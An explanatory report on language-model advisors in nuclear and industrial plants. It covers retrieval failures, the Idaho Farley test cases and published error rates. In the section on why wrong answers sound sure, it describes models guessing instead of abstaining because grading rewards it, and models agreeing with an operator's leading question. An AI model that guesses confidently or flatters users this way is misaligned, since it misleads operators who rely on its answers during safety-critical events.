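# AI advisors in plant operations: wrong answers, cited evidence and acceptable error rates

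## What does an AI advisor do in a plant, and what do operators need during an abnormal event?

An AI advisor is software that answers questions or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. It is built on a language model, a program that learns to write from a large amount of text. Nuclear stations, chemical works and other industrial plants have begun to use advisors because their staff depend on large collections of documents, such as operating procedures, design drawings, maintenance records, regulations and reports of past failures. Employees at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, spent about 15,000 hours a year searching such documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). An advisor lets staff type a question in ordinary language and get a written answer that cites its sources.

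Most such questions come up during normal operation, when a wrong answer wastes someone's afternoon. An abnormal event is a departure from normal operation that needs diagnosis and action before protective systems shut the plant down. These events are harder because operators may have only minutes to do both. How much damage bad advice could do then depends on what other safeguards could keep a mistake from causing an accident.

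### The layers that keep a plant safe

Plant designers use several layers of protection so that no single human or mechanical failure is enough to cause a disaster. The first layer is automatic control. A controller compares a measurement, such as the temperature in a vessel, with a target value and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. It runs continuously and corrects most disturbances without anyone noticing.

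If the measurement drifts past a preset limit anyway, an alarm sounds and the operators take over, working from written procedures. An alarm response procedure lists the likely causes of one alarm and the checks to make. It often refers operators to an abnormal operating procedure, which sets out the steps for a particular fault, such as a lost pump or a leak.

If the operators do not keep a plant within its limits, a safety instrumented system uses independent sensors, logic and valves to bring it to a safe state. In a nuclear station, the reactor protection system does this by dropping control rods into the core, which operators call a trip. Other equipment is ready to inject cooling water. Relief valves and thick-walled buildings provide further protection.

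The safety instrumented system acts without anyone's approval, so a wrong diagnosis in the control room usually leads to an unplanned shutdown rather than an accident. These shutdowns are expensive, and each one tests the safety equipment under real conditions. But operators can override the automatic protection, and a wrong diagnosis can then lead to an accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A panel light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They saw the water level rising in one tank, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency injection that had started automatically. About half the core melted.

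### One event, from first alarm to choice of procedure

A pressurised water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor, keeps its cooling water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure so that the water does not boil. A tank called the pressurizer controls that pressure with electric heaters, which raise it, and a spray of cooler water, which lowers it. If the sensor feeding the pressure controller fails and reads too high, the controller responds as designed. It switches off the heaters and opens the spray valves, and the real pressure starts to fall.

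The broken sensor may well set off the first alarm, for high pressure. Low-pressure alarms from the healthy sensors follow, then alarms from other equipment that depends on the same measurement. (Alarm engineers call it a flood when one operator gets more than about ten new alarms in ten minutes.) The crew silences the alarms, looks at the trends and has to work out why the pressure is falling. The cause could be a failed sensor, a spray valve that has jammed open or a leak somewhere in the cooling circuit.

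A faulty sensor, a leak and an open spray valve look much the same on the pressure gauge alone, so the crew needs other readings to tell them apart. If one pressure sensor disagrees with its neighbours, that sensor is suspect. If water is leaking out, the level in the pressurizer falls and the pumps that top up the circuit work harder, whereas an open spray valve leaves the level roughly steady or even raises it. A leak into the reactor building also raises the humidity and radiation there, though perhaps not at once.

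The crew chooses a procedure based on its diagnosis. For a failed sensor, the operator switches the controller to manual, shuts the spray valves, restores the heaters and then selects a healthy sensor. For a leak, the crew adds water, closes off pipes one after another and tries to measure the loss. If a sensor has failed but the crew diagnoses a leak, the spray valves stay open and pressure keeps falling, even if the crew follows the leak procedure correctly. The protection system trips the reactor at around 130 atmospheres, and with the valves wide open, pressure can fall that far in only a few minutes.

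Operators memorise the first actions for some events of this kind because there is no time to look them up. It is hard to see what an advisor could add, since typing a question, waiting for the answer and opening the cited page would use up most of the time available. An advisor could be more useful in slower events, such as a small leak or a pump seal that deteriorates over an hour, where the crew has time to look something up and a good suggestion might keep them from starting on the wrong response.

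Diagnosis also matters more before a trip than after one. After Three Mile Island, the US industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew can keep the core cooled without first working out what broke. Abnormal operating procedures still mostly start from a named fault. An advisor for abnormal events would therefore be used before a trip, when choosing the wrong procedure does the most harm.

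As the example shows, the crew needs advice that comes from the current revision of the procedure for this unit. The advice should name the reading that would tell one cause from another, and be short enough to take in while alarms are sounding. It also has to fit the present state of the plant, but a tool that only searches documents has no information about that state beyond what the user types in. When the evidence is thin, abstention (declining to answer) serves the crew better than a confidently worded guess.

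### How a retrieval-augmented assistant produces an answer

A language model on its own answers from patterns in its training text, which will rarely have included a given plant's internal procedures. Most plant assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document store and a language model then writes an answer from them.

Long before anyone asks a question, text-recognition software converts scanned pages into text, and a program splits each document into chunks, typically of a few hundred words. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give passages of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. General-purpose embedding models can handle nuclear acronyms poorly. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore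 built their own from 53 million pages of documents held by the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as Power Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Has Entered the Nuclear Industry* describes.

When a question comes in, the same embedding model converts it into a vector *q*, and the software compares *q* with the vector *d* of each chunk. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

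similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) scores 0. The software keeps the few chunks with the highest scores. Many systems also run a keyword search, since a valve number has little meaning for an embedding model to capture.

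A high score shows only that a passage resembles the question. The passage may no longer be in force, or may apply to a different unit. An old revision of a procedure and its replacement may differ by a single number and score almost identically.

Finally, the software gives the language model the question, the chosen chunks, and an instruction to answer from those chunks and cite them. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, adding citations as it goes. The basic version of this pipeline does not check afterwards whether the cited passages support the sentences next to them.

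### Hallucination, mis-retrieval and the right answer from the wrong page

This process produces two kinds of error. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the sources the system was given. Mis-retrieval is fetching a passage that is irrelevant, out of date or about the wrong plant, unit or equipment. An invented example shows the difference. An operator at Unit 2 asks at what bearing temperature to stop a pump, and the current Unit 2 procedure gives 95 °C.

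| Passage the software fetches | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current Unit 2 procedure (95 °C) | 95 °C | Correct, with a sound citation |
| Current Unit 2 procedure (95 °C) | 105 °C | Hallucination: the cited page contradicts the answer |
| Unit 1 procedure (105 °C) | 105 °C | Mis-retrieval: the cited page backs an answer that is false for Unit 2 |
| Superseded Unit 2 procedure (95 °C) | 95 °C | Mis-retrieval, with an answer that happens to be correct |
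| General pump manual (no limit given) | 95 °C | Mis-retrieval and hallucination: a true figure without support |

Read strictly, the definition of hallucination also covers the 105 °C taken from the Unit 1 procedure, because the statement is false. But the language model copied its source accurately, and a better model would have done the same, so the error has to be fixed in the search step or in the labelling of the documents.

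The answer "105 °C" is also a problem for anybody who relies on citations. A claim is supported if a careful reader would accept it based on the cited passage alone, and "105 °C" meets that definition. An operator who opens the cited page will find the number there, and will catch the mistake only by noticing the unit printed in the header.

A test that marks only the final answer will count a correct answer from the superseded procedure as a success, even though the software retrieved the wrong document. If engineers lower the limit from 95 °C to 90 °C in the next revision, the same search may still return 95 °C.

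### Searching documents

Document search is by far the most common use in working plants today. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet, after a six-month pilot. Plants get access through membership of the three industry bodies that helped develop it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets operating standards and inspects plants against them; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that Constellation Energy, which runs the largest US fleet, uses it.

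NIVA, a virtual assistant for US nuclear plants, launched with two working tools, both built to give inline citations to source records. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches accounts of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that NIVA covers the industry's shared knowledge, while a separate Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, connects to a station's own procedures and maintenance history. During an abnormal event such as falling pressurizer pressure, an operator who asked NIVA would presumably get sound general guidance but would still need the station's procedure.

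Adoption has been quick. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Nuclearn, a competing supplier, told IEEE Spectrum that it had more than 65 US partners. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes how staff at the utility Southern Nuclear have built their own AI agents for maintenance, operations and safety work, with thousands of documented uses. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the NRC has had an internal chatbot since August 2025 that answers from its own documents. Many suppliers also compete outside the nuclear industry. The research firm ARC Advisory Group compared 27 suppliers of "industrial copilots" for plant operations, according to a November announcement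 by UptimeAI (2026), one of the 27.

Evidence of accuracy has not kept pace with the launches. Nuclear Engineering International says field work at Diablo Canyon proved that the technology could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but gives no count of questions or mistakes. EPRI's project lead was more careful in March 2026, labelling every screenshot of the tool in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) as unverified output.

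### Troubleshooting equipment

Troubleshooting is more demanding than looking up what a document contains. The advisor has to explain why a particular pump vibrates, for example, and somebody may take a machine apart based on its answer. This risk is tolerable because engineers can usually spend a shift or longer on the problem, read the cited records and disagree with the answer. Nuclearn's Gamma2 model reportedly used 20 years of records to help resolve a long-standing fault in an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant in under four hours. The story, carried by Energy Daily, appears to be the supplier's own account of a single success.

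NIVA's troubleshooting module is late. Austin's schedule had it arriving in the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot planned for later in the year. By early December, neither Atomic Canyon nor its partners appear to have announced the start of that pilot. Nuclear Engineering International describes the plan as a restricted trial at utilities, in which the software takes staff through a problem step by step and suggests possible points of failure. Each suggestion is to carry a citation so that engineers can check the original record before they act.

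### Advice during a live event

Operators who get advice during an event have no time to check it. Such advice also needs live data, which a document store does not hold. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the NIVA and Nuclearn language models are supervised by humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". It seems right that the models don't control the plant, since neither company describes a tool that can move a valve, but it is less certain that they don't influence operations. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment faults and manage alarms in real time. The company says the tool is already live at several nuclear plants and reports faster alarm response, but gives no figures. Its announcement is mostly about engineers sorting nuisance alarms from real ones,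 rather than crews handling a pressure transient, but Equipment AI is still the closest to live event advice of the tools now in nuclear plants.

Diagnostic tools for operators have moved more slowly. Slashdot noted that, as of April 2025, a real-time diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory had not yet entered a commercial nuclear plant. In an article The Markup carried that month, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told CalMatters there was "no way in hell" he would want AI to run a nuclear plant of his at that point.

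Hardly anyone in the industry is proposing to give AI control of a plant, at least for now. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in guidance summarized by the power-plant services company NAES, asks plants to establish before installing a tool whether it only makes recommendations or can influence control. CISA also warns that even an advisory tool can add to an operator's mental load or let manual skills fade. Some engineers outside the nuclear sector treat the advisory role as a first stage. One interviewed by Power Magazine wants people to validate the recommendations until they trust the system enough to hand over one control loop at a time. They would build that trust mostly during routine operation, which includes few extraordinary situations. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, lists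 among the dangers a system "behaving in an unexpected way under an extraordinary situation".

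## How does a retrieval-augmented assistant come to give a confident wrong answer?

A retrieval-augmented assistant can make a mistake when reading the documents, searching them or writing the answer, and the operator sees equally fluent prose in each case. Finding the cause requires examining the question, the retrieved passage and the answer together. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory, did this in 2025 using documents from a working plant.

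### Five failures with the Farley documents

In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant could help engineers apply for a power uprate, which is NRC permission to run a reactor at higher power. They loaded 20 PDF files (6,662 pages) for Joseph M. Farley, a two-reactor station in Alabama. The files contained the plant's operating limits, its final safety analysis report (a detailed description of the design) and a generic document explaining the standard limits for plants of the same type.

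Microsoft's Phi-3-small, a small model, wrote the answers. Its prompt included instructions to reply "I don't know" when unsure and to invent nothing. The five cases are good evidence of how an answer can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with current assistants, which run on far stronger models.

The test questions all covered facts from one sentence in an application that Farley's owner had already submitted. According to that sentence, after a loss-of-coolant accident or a main steam line break, the containment spray system keeps the pressure in the thick-walled containment building around the reactor below the building's design value of 54 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The researchers kept the application out of the document store and tried to recover its facts from the other files.

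The first question was about the containment's peak design pressure, and the model answered 55 psig. The search had returned the generic document, which gives the figure as "[55] psig". The brackets most likely mark a placeholder that each plant replaces with its own number. Farley's safety analysis report gives 54 psig, but the search did not return that page. Mapes and colleagues class this as a retrieval failure, which seems fair, although a careful reader of the generic page would also have noticed the brackets. The model dropped them and gave the figure without qualification. The error is only one psi, but it is in the unsafe direction because it overstates the pressure the building can withstand.

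The researchers then typed the request as bare keywords, "Peak design pressure containment", and the search found the right page. This time the model gave the correct 54 psig but cited table 6.2-6, when the figure was actually in the text of page 6.2-6. The team at first attributed the error to the model misreading its source. Two months later, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) attributed it to the document instead. The retrieved sentence ends with a reference to that table, and the model repeated the reference without checking the table. An engineer who followed the citation would not have found the figure there and might have doubted it, even though it was correct.

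Another question was whether the "CSS" (containment spray system) keeps the pressure below the design value. The model correctly explained that it does. But the search had returned irrelevant text, so the explanation came from the model's training and no Farley page supported it.

A similar question was whether the spray raises or lowers the peak pressure during a "LOCA or MSLB". The model correctly answered that it lowers the pressure, but it expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak" instead of main steam line break. A main steam line break is a violent accident, so a reader who did not know the acronym would have understood nearly the opposite.

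Finally, the researchers asked what MSLB means, and the model correctly answered that it did not know, because the retrieved text did not mention the term. The term does appear in the safety analysis report, but the search missed it, and Mapes and colleagues note that an ordinary text search would have worked better.

The model answered correctly in three of the five cases, but an engineer could not safely have pasted any of those answers into an application.

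### Telling a search failure from a writing failure

Different people are responsible for fixing search failures and writing failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking the search first. If the retrieved passages lack the facts needed for the answer, the search failed, regardless of what the model wrote. If the passages contain those facts but the answer departs from them, the writing failed. If both look sound, a person should check whether the reference answer is wrong. In a test on 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, this rule gave the correct cause 91% of the time. In live use, it would depend on scores from another language model, which also makes mistakes.

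At Farley, the rule would attribute the 55 psig to the search. It would also attribute "minor stationary leak" to the search, because no retrieved passage expanded the acronym. That second attribution is only partly right, because the model invented an expansion when it could have left the acronym as it was.

Search and writing seem to fail about equally often, at least on financial documents. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) classified 20,682 failures from twenty models. Missing or partial retrieval accounted for about 49%, poor comprehension for about 45%, and fabrication for 9%; some failures fell into more than one category.

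### What the software loses before the search begins

Plant archives contain many scanned pages, and text recognition errors carry through to every later stage. In licensing documents, Mapes and colleagues found a heading misread as "SJRVEILLANCE REQUIREMENTS". They also found that CRDM, the acronym for control rod drive mechanism, had turned into CROM, so a keyword search for CRDM would miss those lines.

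*EidosDoc* (2026) describes a system for documents that mix text, tables and charts, and includes a manual review of 50 questions for which the search missed the right passage. About two thirds of the misses came from errors in processing the documents, before anyone asked a question: 28% from text-recognition errors in key numbers or terms, 22% from misread page layout and 16% from faulty descriptions of charts.

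Layout matters because a number in a table can't be interpreted without its row and column headings. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) measured how layout affects parsers, the programs that turn a page into text. With one parser, a keyword search placed the supporting passage in its top five results 49.2% of the time when the page structure was damaged, against 66.7% in a comparison condition. The correct answer still appeared in the top five 81% of the time. A model can therefore take the right figure from a passage that does not support it.

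Graphs are even harder. Mapes and colleagues showed a small vision model a chart of operating limits with several curves on it. The model treated everything below the 2,400 psia curve as acceptable (psia is pressure measured from a vacuum), although the boundary changes with the pressure. Operators use charts like this during events, but a text-only document store may keep little more than their captions.

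Chunking can lead to wrong answers even when the text is perfect. Suppose a procedure says "Perform steps 7 to 12 only if the leak has been isolated", and the software cuts the page after step 8. The second chunk then contains steps 9 to 12 without the condition. If the search returns only that chunk, the model can quote it accurately and still give dangerous advice. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap by a few dozen words, which keeps intact a sentence that would otherwise be cut in half but doesn't recover a condition stated a page earlier. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in law, where an exception may depend on a definition many pages before it.

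### Sister units and old revisions

The procedures for two units at the same station may match almost word for word. Legal contracts can be just as similar, and Reuter and colleagues measured how this affects search. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the chunks that a standard system returned came from the wrong agreement. The lawyers on the team suspect that boilerplate is the cause, since the agreements differ in little more than names and dates, and a 500-character chunk may well contain neither.

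The team then wrote a summary of about 150 characters for each document and put it at the front of every chunk, and the search picked the wrong document much less often. Generic summaries worked better than ones designed with legal experts to bring out the differences between contracts. A plant could presumably label each chunk with its unit, equipment number and revision in the same way. Plants have a handful of near-copies of a document rather than hundreds, so their error rate should be lower than 95%, but a single sister unit's document is enough for the assistant to give the wrong temperature limit.

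Wrong matches also tend to come in groups. *HiKEY* (2026) describes Wikipedia searches that settled on a similar but irrelevant article, then retrieved more chunks from it that reinforced the mistake. If a model receives five passages that are all from the Unit 1 procedure, neither the model nor an operator who opens all five citations will find any disagreement among them.

Superseded revisions cause the same confusion, because similarity scores don't account for dates (*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested this with 100 questions about 34 software documentation files. They compared plain vector search with a search that records each chunk's version and the order of the versions, running both with three language models.

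| Language model | Plain vector search | Search that tracks versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% correct | 55% correct |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% correct | 79% correct |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% correct | 90% correct |

The largest model with plain search barely beat the smallest model with version tracking. On the 20 questions that named a particular version, plain search with the largest model got 55% right, and version tracking got all of them right. Both systems were worse at detecting changes that no changelog mentions, such as a function that disappears between versions. Version tracking got 60% of those questions right, and the systems without it got at most 10%. The test was small and used software manuals, but errors should arise the same way with plant procedures.

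The plant's problem is easier because an operator nearly always wants the revision now in force, whereas a programmer may want the documentation for version 15. Plants already keep a register of current revisions, so the software can exclude everything else before it searches, if someone connects the two systems and keeps them synchronized.

### Operators' wording, valve numbers and the word "not"

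In the Farley tests, the answer depended on how the question was phrased. A full question about the containment's design pressure produced 55 psig, and the bare keywords produced 54. When Mapes and colleagues added the plant's name to the question in the follow-up report, the search returned an irrelevant document and the model gave an "I don't know" response. They also replaced "CSS" with "containment spray system", the name used on the relevant page, but the search still missed that page. Operators in a hurry type shorthand and local nicknames that manuals seldom contain.

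Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tested several methods on multiple-choice questions about which sensor reveals which equipment fault. A method based on vector search got 71% of the original questions right, but about 30% after the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options and changed their labels. A language model trained for the task fell from 88% to about 41%. Rewording probably accounts for only part of the drop, since the order and labels of the options changed too.

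An embedding model captures little meaning from valve numbers, so it can confuse two tags that differ only in their last letter, even if the valves are on opposite sides of a building. Keyword search distinguishes such tags but misses synonyms. In Damarla and Zhu's test, the better of two keyword methods scored 59%, vector search scored 71%, and a combination of keyword and vector search scored 73%.

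Retrieval can also lose the order of steps. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested it on household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet. Vector search worked well when the objects were familiar and much worse when they were new, sometimes matching a cleaning task with a heating one. Krishnan concludes that the embeddings treated a procedure as an unordered bag of words. The test used a small embedding model, and larger ones may do better. In a plant, a search that ignores order could match "open the valve, then start the pump" with the reverse, which can wreck the pump.

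Negation raises a similar problem. "Stop the injection pump" and "do not stop the injection pump" share nearly all their words, and embedding models tend to place such pairs close together. There is little evidence from industry on this problem. All the methods in Damarla and Zhu's test did better on negative questions than on positive ones, apparently because it is easier to rule an option out than to pick the right one. That result is weak evidence about searches for a procedure step in which "not" reverses the action.

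### When the documents and the model's training disagree

Even when the search works, the model may answer from its training instead, because nothing in the basic pipeline enforces the instruction to use the retrieved text. The answer about the containment spray came entirely from training, and it was correct because spray systems work much the same way at many plants. An answer from training would have been more likely to be wrong if the question had been about a plant-specific setpoint.

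More capable systems can also rely on their training. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) describes an agent that plans its own searches. An automated judge marked 38 of the agent's 200 answers as correct even though the retrieved evidence did not fully cover them. A reviewer would have to verify those answers separately.

A model that simply defers to the documents can still be wrong. For the Farley containment, deferring produced 55 psig, while the laboratory's in-house assistant AiVA, which is based on GPT-4o, gave the correct 54 without documents. But OpenAI's o1-pro, a stronger reasoning model, answered 50 to much the same question. Mapes and colleagues also put 450 questions drawn from the Farley application to several models, with and without retrieved pages. AiVA's score fell from 58.7 out of 100 to 52.7 with one search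 method and to 46.3 with another, while a small Llama model's score rose from 32.9 to above 41 with either method. The most likely explanation is that poor passages led AiVA to get some facts wrong that it would otherwise have got right. However, another model graded the answers, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

Text that engineers supply only as an example can also end up in an answer. When the Idaho team asked AiVA to draft part of the Farley application, they gave it the matching sections from other plants as models of style, along with ten retrieved pages. The draft gave the maximum temperature of the water entering the reactor as 553.8 °F, but Farley's is 541.1 °F. It also named the wrong edition of the engineering code and described a review of the design conditions that nobody had done.

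For plant use, it still seems better to make the model follow the documents, because staff can find and correct a bad page but not a wrong figure the model learned in training. This policy depends on the documents being accurate. If an attacker changes a value in a procedure, the model will repeat the false value and cite the procedure correctly.

### Why the wrong answer sounds as sure as the right one

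Phi-3-small generated 55 psig and 54 psig in nearly identical sentences. A model's tone comes largely from its training, and several parts of that training encourage definite answers.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. They compare writing a correct statement with an apparently easier task, which is to sort plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

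error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible but false ones. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are around the threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So if a model cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones, it will also write false ones.

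Arbitrary facts are the hardest for a model to get right, because it can't infer them from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Plant setpoints are similar. A few appear in public licensing documents, perhaps once, and many appear nowhere outside the plant.

Later training is supposed to correct this, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains minor hallucinations.

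Retrieval gives a model fewer occasions to guess but doesn't change its incentive to guess. When a search comes back empty or ambiguous, a model that has learned from such tests still gains by answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) count retrieval among the effective remedies but note that hallucination persists in the best models.

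Their proposed repair is to put a price on mistakes and announce it in the question. With a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is +0.5, so it should answer. A plant could in principle set *t* higher for a question about stopping a pump than for one about finding a form, but a model that has never trained under such a rule may not follow it well.

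Human feedback also encourages confident answers. Many developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. An operator who asks "It's a spray valve, isn't it?" may therefore be more likely to get a yes.

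This training can also weaken calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. Larger models can still estimate reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct, but their written answers may not reflect that estimate.

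However, better calibration would do little about mis-retrieval. When the retrieved page contains "[55] psig", a model can be justifiably confident that the page gives 55, but the operator needs to know whether 55 is correct for the plant.

According to Kalai and colleagues, a system can avoid hallucinating entirely if it answers a fixed set of questions from a database and declines everything else. This is compatible with a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, provided that declining to answer does not count as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point about abstention. Plants would have to accept a tool that often declines to answer, and staff may stop using it.

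### What stronger models have fixed

Models' tendency to make up an answer when none is available has fallen the most. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 bacteria with made-up names and were explicitly allowed to answer "NA". GPT-5 declined 97.5% of the time, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters only 8%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, had the best score at 99.5%, so size clearly doesn't explain all of the variation. The financial test found a similar spread, with hallucination rates from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13% for Mistral 3. An assistant built on a current model would be much less likely to produce a "minor stationary leak".

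Stronger models are also better at finding a fact in the pages they receive. For two other stations, Byron and Braidwood, the Idaho team's search picked ten pages out of 10,530. One of the ten gave a design temperature of 650 °F and a pressure of 2,500 psia. AiVA extracted both figures, but the small models failed. Sensitivity to wording has been harder to reduce. In February 2025 an OpenAI research agent gave the right containment pressure for all six plant entries in a test, then got Braidwood's wrong when the researchers added "in psig" to the question. Models have improved a great deal since, but that result is still a good reason to test any new assistant with several phrasings of each question.

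Errors involving the wrong unit or an old revision depend less on the model, because even an excellent model cannot use a page that the search didn't return. A strong model can help if the software lets it search again after a poor result. The agent for nuclear regulatory documents worked roughly this way, and a retrieval miss explained only one of its 38 wrong answers. Such an agent might well have noticed the square brackets around the 55 and searched for Farley's own figure. It would have had much less reason to search again if the generic page had printed the number without brackets, or if the chunk had come from a sister unit's procedure with the header cut off.

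## How often do these assistants err on plant questions?

Published error rates for these assistants range from a few per cent to more than half. The rates vary partly with the model and partly with how researchers worded their questions and what they counted as an error. Nearly all the figures come from tests on documents or exam papers. One set comes from a small pilot at a utility, and none comes from operators handling an abnormal event.

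### Troubleshooting procedures on naval ships

The test closest to an operator's problem used ship manuals. Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder, documents one of its naval systems in more than 100 manuals with hundreds of procedures in each, and many procedures start from the same symptoms. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) drew 25 sets of symptoms at random and wrote four questions about each, 100 in all. Each question used either the manual's own wording or more generic synonyms, and either named the document containing the procedure or didn't. Unlike a veteran who knows the manuals, a newcomer might neither use the exact wording nor name the document.

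The manuals had to stay on the company's own computers, so the team ran small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each question, the software fetched four passages. These included the right one 41% of the time when the question used the manual's wording and 19% of the time when it used synonyms. The software never fetched five of the 25 procedures, even when the question used the exact wording.

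The team then read the answers from the best model, Qwen, and sorted them by hand.

| How the question was asked | All steps given | Some steps given | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's wording, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's wording, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Each row covers only 25 answers, so the 8% represents two wrong answers and could easily have been one or four by chance. The rise from two wrong answers to fourteen is much harder to attribute to chance.

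The "all steps" column also overstates accuracy. In the top row, seven of the sixteen complete answers included steps that the procedure does not contain, so only nine of the 25 answers gave the procedure exactly. An extra check may do no harm, but an operator can't know that without opening the manual. Rossi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and want the assistant to show its sources with every answer.

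Only 8% of the answers were wrong, even though the search missed the right passage more than half the time. Many of the procedures are similar, so a passage about a neighbouring fault can supply some of the right steps. The two sets of figures also can't be compared run for run, because the search results cover many runs and the hand-sorted answers come from one model.

Vague questions got poor answers. For example, "What should I do if the CIP pump leaks?" leaves open whether the leak is at a seal or a pipe fitting. Questions that combined two conditions, such as a stopped compressor with an oil message on its display, also got poor answers. This is a concern for plant use because an abnormal event usually produces several symptoms at once.

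Current frontier models are far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and would surely write better answers from the same four passages, but they would also have trouble when the search missed the right passage.

### When the procedure is not in the store

Because no set of manuals covers every fault, Rossi and colleagues tested Qwen on undocumented ones by deleting the right procedure from the store but leaving the description of the fault's symptoms. When the question named the document, Qwen's answers were wrong 52% of the time, whether the question used the manual's wording or synonyms. Without the document's name, they were wrong 68% of the time with the manual's wording and 72% with synonyms. In most of the errors, Qwen used a procedure for another fault, merged several procedures into one, or gave advice too general to carry out.

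With the store empty, 56% to 72% of the answers were wrong, which is hardly worse. Qwen could apparently guess many procedures from its training alone. Some are simple enough to guess, such as checking the cable and then replacing the sensor when a vibration reading is missing.

Rossi and colleagues see some promise here, because a half-right suggestion may help a crew that has no procedure at all. That seems reasonable on a ship with a dead desalination pump, but it is more dangerous in a control room, because an improvised procedure looks just like a documented one. The best reply would usually be that the manuals don't cover the fault, but the three grades (all steps, some steps, wrong) gave no credit for saying so. The team recommends that safety-critical systems clearly mark which parts of an answer came from a document and which the model inferred.

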